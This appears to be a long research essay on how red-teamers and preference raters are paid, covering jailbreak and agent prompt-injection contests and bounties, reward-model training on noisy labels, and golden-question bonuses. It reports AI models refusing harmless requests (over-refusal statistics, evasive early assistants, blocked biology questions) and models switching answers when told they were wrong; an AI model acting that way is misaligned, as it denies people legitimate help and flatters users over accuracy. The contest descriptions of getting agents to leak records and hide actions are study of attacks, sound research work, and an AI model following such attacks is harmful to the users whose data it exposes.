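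Ten small awards were worth as much as one large one. If someone with a working method needs 10 minutes for each new example, she earns $300 an hour at $50 each. If a systematic demonstration takes her four hours, the $500 award pays her $125 an hour. On these invented numbers, she would have no financial reason to pursue the larger award, although the company would learn much more from the demonstration.

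But the $50 awards did some good. One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single examples and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. He then won some small awards, but was frustrated again when the rules changed. After several conversations with the panel, he submitted two systematic demonstrations, which won $500 each, and he received another $1,000 for the best body of work. His awards totaled $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out, so presumably about seven of them were for $50. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small awards, and wouldn't have done the better work if the panel had kept paying for single jailbreaks.

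They don't report how many of the 200 reports the panel accepted. Some decisions were hard because the harm depended on why the user wanted the information, or on a particular country's laws and customs. While reading the reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than intended. Some reports may therefore have described a fault in the event's set-up.

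Participants could challenge any claim in the documentation, but most tried to get past the filter. A policy researcher instead showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The Allen Institute had disclaimed that use, but in a document the participants hadn't seen. The panel then changed the documentation. A list of forbidden answers might not have included this problem.

### Contests with fixed targets

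Gray Swan, an AI security company, avoids many of these arguments by deciding in advance what its contestants must achieve. In March and April 2025, it ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which people attacked AI agents. These are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. A typical target was to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. The contest had 44 targets and 22 models, and contestants couldn't see the models' names. A success against one target on one model was called a break.

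Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides the $171,800 in prizes as follows.

| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | Most breaks, in rankings for the separate stages and the whole contest |
| $45,000 | Each break, as an equal share of a fixed pool |
| $25,800 | Being first to hit every target in a stage on a given model, at $300 a time |
| $10,000 | Finding the most harmless requests that models wrongly refused |
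| $5,000 | A first break by a newcomer, at $100 each |

A contestant could score only once for each target on each model, so repeating a success earned nothing. The prize pools were also fixed, so additional breaks reduced the payment per break without raising the total cost. A $15,000 pool was worth $5 a break if there were 3,000 breaks and $1 if there were 15,000. At DEF CON, by contrast, the organisers paid another $50 for every additional award.

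Paying for wrongly refused requests was unusual, since most red-team prizes reward only harmful answers. A developer who sees only harmful answers may respond by making the model refuse too much. Gray Swan let contestants score with nearly the same attack on several models, but required each wrongly refused request to be meaningfully different from the contestant's others, even if they involved different models.

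AI judges ruled on each break instantly, and contestants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). That is an average of 64 successes per combination of target and model, so contestants must have found many of the same weaknesses.

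When the organisers later selected attacks for a permanent test of AI agents, they used a stricter AI judge. An attack could therefore have counted towards a prize without being good enough for the test. The paper doesn't report how many attacks the stricter judge rejected, a number that would have shown how lenient the original judges were.

### What the judges accepted and what they counted twice

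A later Gray Swan contest, with $40,000 in prizes, recorded more of the steps between an attempt and a success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for 464 contestants and 13 models.

| Stage | Number | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 100% |
| Submitted for judging | 67,634 | 25% |
| Accepted | 8,648 | 3.2% |

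Contestants saw the agent's response before they decided whether to submit it, yet the judges accepted only 13% of submissions. To be accepted, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with every score required to be above 7.

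The low confirmation rate isn't surprising. Submitting took almost no work, so contestants had little reason to hold back a doubtful attack. Automatic judging also let the organisers reject false reports with little effort. With human judges, as at DEF CON, the 59,000 rejected submissions would have been unmanageable.

The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and target, but near-copies remained. Among the 2,679 successful attacks they selected for further tests, one group of 63 had almost identical wording. One contestant submitted all 63, which worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. This contestant closely resembles the invented red-teamer who submitted one finding forty times.

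Those 63 successes show how widely the weakness applies, which can help a developer decide how urgent a repair is. But they are much less useful for training a filter than 63 unrelated attacks would be. Dziemian and colleagues left repeated uses of the same strategy in their data because they couldn't see a clear way to decide which ones to remove.

Some accepted attacks also succeeded partly by luck. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, including close to half on some models. A contestant with unlimited tries will eventually succeed with an unreliable attack. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Running each attack several times before accepting it would separate reliable attacks from lucky ones, and would take little extra effort when the judging is automatic.

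### One large reward for a broad failure

Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have offered much larger rewards for universal jailbreaks, which are rarer. These are single methods that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak that exposed a weakness in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons.

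To win, people had to find one method that got detailed answers to all ten questions on a list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. The safeguards they attacked also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that none existed. If people find one every 1,000 hours on average, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 hours will produce none. This assumes every hour is equally productive, but a beginner's hour is clearly less productive than an expert's.

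In February 2025 Anthropic opened the new version to the public for a week, with eight questions. It offered no prize at first, but two days in it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants got through all eight, all in the last two days.

Anthropic had to use judgement to decide who had won. It accepted one of the four methods as universal and called another borderline, because its user had to change it substantially for some questions. The other two didn't qualify. Anthropic also paid prizes to the two entrants who hadn't won an original one, which brought the total to $55,000. This was generous and probably avoided a dispute, but entrants couldn't have worked out from the published rules what they would earn.

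An AI system graded the answers during the week, but it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if it had run the grader again. It regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short of the end, because a single grading error could have cost them thousands of dollars.

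Anthropic later announced that it had raised its top reward to $25,000 in an invitation-only programme run with HackerOne. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $25,000 for the first single prompt, or written request, that worked on all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. Participants had to apply or receive an invitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five.

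A longer list of questions makes the reward harder to win by luck. A method with an independent 80% chance of working on each question will get through all five questions 33% of the time, but through all ten only 11% of the time. A longer list also excludes methods that work on nine questions out of ten, which could be nearly as dangerous.

Both OpenAI programmes let the company give smaller awards in such cases at its discretion, so participants couldn't know in advance what a partial success was worth. The workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs did worse when most of their pay was uncertain, and red-teamers may also give up early if they have to trust the company to be generous.

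In July 2026 OpenAI turned the scheme into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many reports it received or accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether it raised the reward because few people had won or because it wanted more winners.

### What each unit of pay encourages

These programmes paid for quite different things, and most combined several of them.

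| What earns money | Variety | Severity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completed conversation | Low if a template saves time | Up to the worker | High |
| Each harmful answer | Low once someone has a method that works | Often minor, unless the organisers set the targets | High |
| The first finding of a kind | Higher, if the kinds are broad | Depends on how organisers define the kinds | Low within each kind |
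| One method that works on many questions | Low, since one method is enough | High | Low |
| A flaw shown on a sample | High if any claim is open to challenge | Depends on the claim | Low, since the examples form one report |

The table is based mostly on reasoning about incentives and on what happened in individual programmes. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned red-teamers to different units of pay.

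Paying only for the first finding of each kind works well only if the organiser defines "kind" well. Gray Swan's scoring counted breaking the same target on two models as two breaks, so one method could earn points 22 times. If an organiser instead counts every use of one method as the same finding, people have to look for new methods, but someone must then judge which methods are different. Dziemian and colleagues couldn't settle that question even with access to all the attacks.

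Paying only the first finder creates the same race as in bug bounties, and it may also end the search too early. After someone wins the prize for the first universal jailbreak, others gain little by looking for a second, even though the second may exploit a weakness that remains after the developer fixes the first.

Fixed targets prevent people from exaggerating severity, because the organisers decide beforehand how bad each target is. The organisers of the large bounties go further and pay only for failures in the areas they fear most. But people then stop looking for other failures. Nobody working through a list of chemical weapons questions, for example, would have reported that a model gives bad legal advice.

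A flaw shown on a sample is probably the most useful finding for a developer, because it comes with an estimate of how often the failure happens. It also takes the most explaining. DEF CON participants were used to proving that a break-in was possible, which takes only one working example. Many needed personal help from the panel to write an acceptable report. This worked in one room over two days but would be expensive for a bounty that receives thousands of reports.

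### A count of successes is not a failure rate

Red-team results have the same limit as tests made of questions that models fail. Red-teamers choose requests they expect to cause trouble, so the share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Even as a measure of resistance to attack, the success rate depends heavily on what the researchers count. In the 2025 contest, 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it counts user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts.

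In the later contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that resisted best, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but contestants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). The first figure is more relevant to a company that expects an occasional clumsy attack, and the second to one that expects determined attackers.

Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout that contest. Suppose contestants make 20,000 attempts on one model and 5,000 on another, and 3% succeed in each case. The first model will have 600 recorded failures and the second 150, even though they are equally easy to attack. So larger prizes can make a model look worse just by attracting more attempts. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, 46% of the attacks were on a single model out of the twelve, because Anthropic wanted more training data from it.

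Dividing by the number of attempts corrects for the amount of effort but not for its quality. Contestants learn as they go and can use what worked on one model against the next. The organisers of the 2025 contest warned that OpenAI's o3 might have looked more vulnerable than it was because they added it late. Skilled people may also choose different models from beginners.

The number of participants can be misleading in the same way. Anthropic reported 339 participants in its public test, but its chart shows 339 people passing the first question. The total probably leaves out anyone who tried but didn't pass it, so the four who finished may be fewer than 4 in 339 of those who tried.

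Contestants often had advantages that real attackers lack. In the later Gray Swan contest, they could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. Anthropic's public test gave people instant feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, which a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions.

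A developer who wants to know how often a model fails in ordinary use needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, judged by people who earn the same whatever they conclude. That sample will probably miss failures that only a skilled attacker can cause. Paying people to attack the model can uncover those failures, but the results can't be used to calculate how often it fails in ordinary use.

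### Skill and persistence

The main argument for paying by result is that hard problems need skilled people who keep trying. Anthropic's public test is a good example, since participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and the first complete success came on the sixth day. A crowd worker paid per conversation would have had no reason to spend days on the same eight questions. Anthropic's $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 per hour, close to the lowest rate it had paid on Mechanical Turk.

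Open contests can also find people an employer would overlook. The best red-teamer in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The work has since become more technical, and the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

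Fredrikson doesn't think prize money is enough to keep people involved. He said Gray Swan's community of about 15,000 people would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to retain them. It now offers easier challenges for beginners, training certificates and a route into paid testing. The ten best performers in the 2025 contest were also promised fast-tracked job interviews. Because these rewards are offered alongside the prizes, it is hard to tell how much of participants' effort is due to the prize money.

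Other arrangements can attract effort too. Anthropic's 2022 workers said they enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful, and its salaried staff found attacks that the crowd had missed. Anthropic's public test doesn't isolate the effect of money. The successes came after the company announced the prizes, but the later questions may have taken several days to solve anyway.

Paying by result also moves the risk from the company to the red-teamer. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes averaged about $86 per contestant for a month-long contest, and much of the money went to a few top-ranked people. Contestants who had earned less than $100 weren't paid at the time but could carry the amount over to a later contest. Someone who depends on a steady income may well prefer an hourly wage, even if they would be very good at finding failures.

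## Paid preference labels and the reward models trained on them

Developers use preference labels to train a model to write the kind of answer that raters prefer, whereas red-team reports mostly show them where a model fails. A rater's shortcuts can therefore affect how the finished system behaves. Pay per task tempts raters to guess, while pay per flag tempts them to call too many answers harmful, and these habits damage the model in very different ways.

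### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, r, but raters supply only comparisons, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means people choose each answer half the time, a gap of 1.39 means 80% choose A, and a gap of 4.6 means 99% do. If a share p of people prefer A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

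Training adjusts the scores to minimise −ln P, summed over all the labels, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Each label pushes the gap between the two scores towards that choice, with a push equal to the probability the model gave the other choice. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer A and the gap has reached 1.39. Each of the 80 labels for A widens the gap with a push of 0.2, and each of the 20 labels for B narrows it with a push of 0.8. Both sides add up to 16, so the gap stays at 1.39. In practice a pair often gets only one label, and the model has to estimate the 80% from many similar pairs.

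The developer then trains the AI system to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 16.

### Raters who guess

Suppose a rater earns £0.30 per comparison, a rate from the chatbot study mentioned at the start, and needs 90 seconds to read both answers properly. At that pace, she makes £12 an hour. If she guesses on 40% of the pairs and spends 10 seconds on each of those, she makes almost £19.

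Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe such a rater with a simple model. She labels a share θ of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful people prefer A with probability p, her labels favour A with probability

θ·p + (1 − θ)/2

With θ at 0.6, an 80% preference appears in the labels as 68% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2), so the reward model learns a smaller gap between the two responses' scores.

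| True preference for A | Preference in the labels | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still scores higher in every row, but the training signal is weaker. With β at 0.5, a gap of 0.75 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 4.5 instead of 16.

A developer who noticed this could lower β, but that would fully compensate only if every gap had shrunk by the same factor. Guessing shrinks the largest gaps most, so a preference that almost everybody shares ends up looking like one that four people in five share. This is a particular problem for safety, where the clearest preferences may be the ones against dangerous answers.

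Other kinds of carelessness could be easier to correct. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also considers a model in which θ multiplies every gap. With θ at 0.6, the gap of 1.39 becomes 0.83, and the gap of 4.60 becomes 2.76, still a 94% preference. This model fits someone who skims every pair but notices the obvious cases, while the coin-toss model fits someone who skips some pairs.

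Guessing is hard to catch because careful people also disagree. Suppose an expert checks a rater's work on pairs where each of them, when careful, would choose response A 80% of the time. A fully careful rater will match the expert on 68% of the pairs, and a rater who guesses on 40% of the pairs will match on 61%. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 480 comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues found similar figures for three of the four real datasets they examined, where even an ideal test needed roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford that many expert checks could have the experts do the labelling instead. Golden questions with clear answers reduce the number of checks needed.

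Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases, and their justifications were as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write. Some justified the answer they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. Earlier experiments found the same thing when people chose between photographs of faces, so these participants weren't necessarily careless. If people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made, a written reason is weak evidence that a rater read both answers.

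### Flags that lean the same way

Now suppose raters look at 10,000 answers, of which 2% are unsafe, and catch 90% of the unsafe ones.

| | 1% of harmless answers flagged | 5% of harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 180 |
| False flags | 98 | 490 |
| Precision | 65% | 27% |

If the 490 false flags were random, a developer could remove most of them by having three people judge each answer and taking the majority vote. If each person independently flags a harmless answer 5% of the time, at least two of the three will flag it only 0.7% of the time.

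But false flags tend to fall on answers that look dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of the answers concern medicine or computer security, 2% of these are unsafe too, and 400 of the 490 false flags fall on them. Raters then flag 42% of the answers on these subjects, and only 4% of those flags are correct. They flag 3% of the other answers, and 64% of those flags are correct. A filter trained on these flags would learn to treat the subject itself as a strong sign of danger. Voting hardly helps, because the raters have doubts about the same answers. If each rater flags 41% of the harmless answers on these subjects, a majority of three will still flag 36%.

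Flags can also affect a reward model's training, since a developer might treat an unflagged answer as better than a flagged answer to the same request. Refusals are unlikely to be flagged. Suppose careful raters would prefer a helpful medical answer to a refusal 70% of the time, but 40% of the labels come from other sources.

| Where the other 40% of labels come from | Preference for the helpful answer | Fitted gap |
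|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 70% | 0.85 |
| Coin tosses | 62% | 0.49 |
| People who always favour the refusal | 42% | −0.32 |

The same amount of bad data weakens the preference in one case and reverses it in the other. The preference reverses once one-sided labels exceed about 29% of the total. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help, because the extra labels only reinforce the reward model's preference for refusals.

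### Experiments with deliberately spoiled labels

Researchers have measured the effect of bad labels by adding errors on purpose. Wu used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs of answers, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. Wu then trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on pairs with unaltered labels.

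Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score, hardly changed at first. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two answers' scores was much more sensitive. It halved with about 16% of the labels wrong in the smaller model's case, and about 33% in the larger model's.

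By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap for an 80% preference should halve when 22% of the labels are swapped, which lies between Wu's two results. A random guess is wrong only half the time, so guessing on 40% of the pairs does as much damage as swapping 20% of them. The smaller model would therefore lose half its signal if raters guessed on about a third of the pairs. A developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss this loss.

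Wu also tested errors concentrated on particular pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. In the first case, the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. This is surprising because an error on a near-tie should matter less than one on an obvious case. Wu's explanation is that close calls supply a large part of what a reward model learns. If so, this is a problem for paid labelling, because close calls take the longest to judge and are the most tempting to guess. But Wu reversed every label in the group, which is much harsher than guessing.

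Wu tested whether reward models trained on swapped labels choose worse answers. An AI model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 requests. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded that answer. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selected answers improved on a random one, and at 50% they didn't improve at all. Yet even the reward model trained with 50% of labels swapped gave its selected answers higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so anyone who relied on those scores would have thought the system was improving.

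*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It tested reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which they pick the better of two answers.

| Errors in the training labels | Average score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.843 |
| 25% random | 0.804 |
| Systematic shifts of various sizes | 0.808 to 0.846 |
| 100% random | 0.532 |

Scores on the safety questions held up especially well, probably because many safety preferences are clear. They started at 0.897 and stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 under every kind of error except completely random labels. However, these scores count correct choices, which Wu found to be an insensitive measure. An average also can't show whether a reward model has learned to mark down harmless answers on a single subject.

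Some developers skip the reward model and train the AI system directly on preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested DPO with labelling errors that were more likely on some pairs than on others. Its accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers dropped sharply as errors increased. A version of DPO that estimated each label's chance of being wrong, and adjusted for it, performed best at every error rate. That approach depends on errors following a pattern that a program can detect, such as a link with answer length.

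### Correcting real labels

Real preference labels contain a lot of disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, and Liu, Wang and colleagues cite error rates above 20% for many datasets. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their own raters 63% of the time.

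But careful people also disagree when the choice is close. If 70% of them prefer A in a typical pair, two of them will agree 58% of the time. Low agreement may therefore reflect hard questions rather than carelessness, and the figures don't measure the effect of pay.

Correcting doubtful labels can still improve the trained system. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find labels that looked wrong, and reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Training with DPO on either the original or the corrected labels produced a system that beat the starting one, but the corrected labels gave a larger margin on both datasets. The corrections must have fixed more errors than they introduced, at least by the standard used to judge the answers.

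This remedy works much better for random errors than for one-sided ones. In the medical example, the reward model has learned to prefer refusals, although 42% of the labels favour the helpful answer. If the developer used that model to find mistakes, it would pick out and reverse those 42%, which all come from careful raters. So a person who isn't paid per flag has to check at least a sample.

Developers can also train on badly wrong preferences without realising it. Wu describes a case that had nothing to do with raters' pay. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose ratings come from an AI model, had a scoring fault that people found only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the fault changed which answer counted as best in nearly half of the examples.

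### How models learned to refuse, and how much they still do

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) explains that Anthropic's early assistants became evasive because crowd workers' preference labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They often refused to discuss controversial subjects and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

Raters favoured refusals because they were judging which of two answers was less harmful, and a refusal nearly always is. Pay per flag didn't cause this preference, since most of Anthropic's red-team workers at the time earned a fixed amount per task, whichever answer they chose. Pay per flag would add a financial reason to favour refusals.

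Over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests, often happens because a request contains words that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse many harmless ones like this.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of mistake in 21 downloadable models, most of them small and fairly old. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which combines requests that look more dangerous than they are with some truly harmful ones.

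| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones was close to zero (−0.03). If the models differed only in their threshold for refusing, those that refused more harmless requests would have answered fewer harmful ones. Some models are better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, while DeepSeek and Llama look more like models with opposite thresholds.

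The false refusals also clustered by subject, as in the medical example. On a different test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. The related Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Models from the same family behaved alike across sizes and generations, so Al Hasan and Biswas think the cause lies more in how developers finish training the models than in their design. They didn't examine the labels or the raters' pay.

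The leading models now refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results on sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages. Anthropic adds safety instructions in its chat app that make the model more cautious.

| Claude Fable 5.1 | Without the app's instructions | In the chat app |
|---|---|---|
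| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.7% | 99.5% |

How good this trade is depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 2% of 10,000 requests were harmful and the rest were like the harmless ones in the test, the instructions would prevent about 10 harmful answers and cause 33 needless refusals. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer needless refusals, because most requests aren't about sensitive subjects.

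The trade-off is worse in some specialised work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

These tests leave out most of the refusals that users of the strongest models complain about, because those come from classifiers, separate programs that block requests on dangerous subjects. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model answered in its place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could also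 help someone make a weapon (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Anthropic chose to block some harmless cybersecurity work when it released Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable and the company wanted a wider safety margin. A high rate of false refusals on medical or security questions is weak evidence of skewed labels, since the developer may have deliberately set a low threshold for refusing.

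### Pay, spam and labels written by AI

Academic studies usually report what they pay raters, and the ones described so far paid per comparison, per batch of conversations or per hour. Companies disclose less. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it hires workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. It promises them fair pay but doesn't specify whether it pays by the hour, by the task or by result. Economists have proposed bonuses for careful labelling, but their proposals aren't evidence that laboratories pay such bonuses.

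None of these accounts shows a laboratory paying raters per flag, and none traces a fault in a deployed reward model to the way raters were paid. The link between per-flag pay and weaker reward models is inferred from separate findings. In the planet experiment, pay per mark produced more false marks, and in the experiments with spoiled labels, errors weakened reward models. None of these studies paid raters in different ways, trained a reward model on each group's labels and compared the results.

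Spam on large labelling projects is better documented. The best-known case involves Scale AI, which hires freelancers to produce training data for AI companies. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about a project to train Google's AI systems, and Landymore summarises the magazine's findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The project was supposed to use experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 it attracted many people who submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people still got paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them. Some of those Scale AI did catch disguised their location and came back. A former manager recalled that the company once assigned 800 spammers to a single team.

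Scale AI said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. If those safeguards worked, the spam cost Scale AI money but didn't harm Google's models. Landymore doesn't explain how the contractors' pay was calculated, so we can't tell from this case whether pay per task was worse than pay per hour. Weak checks on applicants' qualifications may have mattered more than how the contractors were paid.

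Stricter checks also have drawbacks. Scale AI left many of its project files open to anyone with the link, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Some listed workers suspected of cheating, and others recorded pay disputes and people whom the company had "mistakenly banned". But Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a freelancer on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, who wrote that people cheated, then complained when they were removed and didn't get paid. This freelancer had earned almost $2,000 there.

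Supervisors on the Google project were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI-written text. It might catch a long explanation pasted from a chatbot, but it can't detect that a chatbot chose a preference label, because the label is a single click that looks the same whoever made the choice.

A rater who consults an AI system could improve the data, since the system's choice may well be better than a coin toss. But the developer risks paying for human judgement and unknowingly getting an existing model's preferences instead. Raters who use the same AI system will also agree with each other, and each will probably make the same choice if shown a pair twice, so a company that measures quality by agreement would rank them among its best workers.

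The answer a rater gets from an AI system also depends on how she asks. Wu had AI models choose between two answers, then told them the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched 91% of the time. Newer models may switch less often, but a rater who guesses first and then asks a chatbot to agree could get her own guess back, along with a convincing explanation to submit.

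## Ways to pay for feedback that reward being right

Companies would rather pay for accurate feedback than for a lot of it, but nobody knows the right answer to most of what raters judge. A company can plant some items with known answers, compare raters with each other, ask them how sure they are, or charge them for reports that turn out to be wrong. Each method gives raters a reason to be accurate but still leaves them some way to earn the money without reading carefully.

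### Bonuses for passing golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a simple contract. The company uses a rater's answers to golden questions to estimate how carefully she worked. It pays every rater the same base amount and adds a bonus if the estimate is above a set threshold.

Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of the golden questions right, and a rater who guesses on 40% of the pairs gets 77% right. If passing requires at least nine correct answers out of ten golden questions, the careful rater passes 91% of the time and the guesser 29%. Both earn £30 for 100 comparisons at £0.30 each. If each guess saves 80 seconds, guessing on 40 comparisons saves 53 minutes, worth almost £11 at £12 an hour. The bonus for passing must therefore be more than about £17 for careful work to pay better.

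People may not respond to the size of a bonus so precisely. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, offered people between 4 and 32 cents for spotting all five differences between two pictures. People offered larger bonuses did no better, but changes in the bonus mattered. When it fell from 32 cents to 4 for a second pair of pictures, people's scores fell by about 0.8 differences relative to those who kept the 32 cents. In the typo experiments, larger bonuses did help. A company should probably test several sizes before settling on one, and avoid starting high and cutting later.

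A rater can also do just enough to pass. If the pass mark is 80 out of 100 golden questions, someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs still passes about 96% of the time. Because raters can adjust their effort in this way, extra golden questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If raters' habits were fixed, uncertainty about who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grew. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when raters adjust their effort to the test, this uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

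In their companion paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues find an advantage in paying in proportion to the score instead. They compare each contract with an ideal one in which the company can observe care directly. With a proportional bonus, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. This is probably because a proportional bonus rewards improvement at every score, while a pass mark mainly motivates people close to it.

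The golden questions need clear answers and should look like the rest of the work. If careful people split evenly on a question, a rater's answer to it doesn't show whether that rater was careful. Raters who notice that a question looks unusual can be careful on that one alone. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts review the selection. They recommend using at least a few dozen golden questions, because workers can more easily game a small set.

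They tested the second requirement on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Ninety people each judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. For half the participants, the golden questions included a sentence telling them which answer to choose. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden questions right.

| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on the other pairs, people who failed |
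|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told people which answer to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% |

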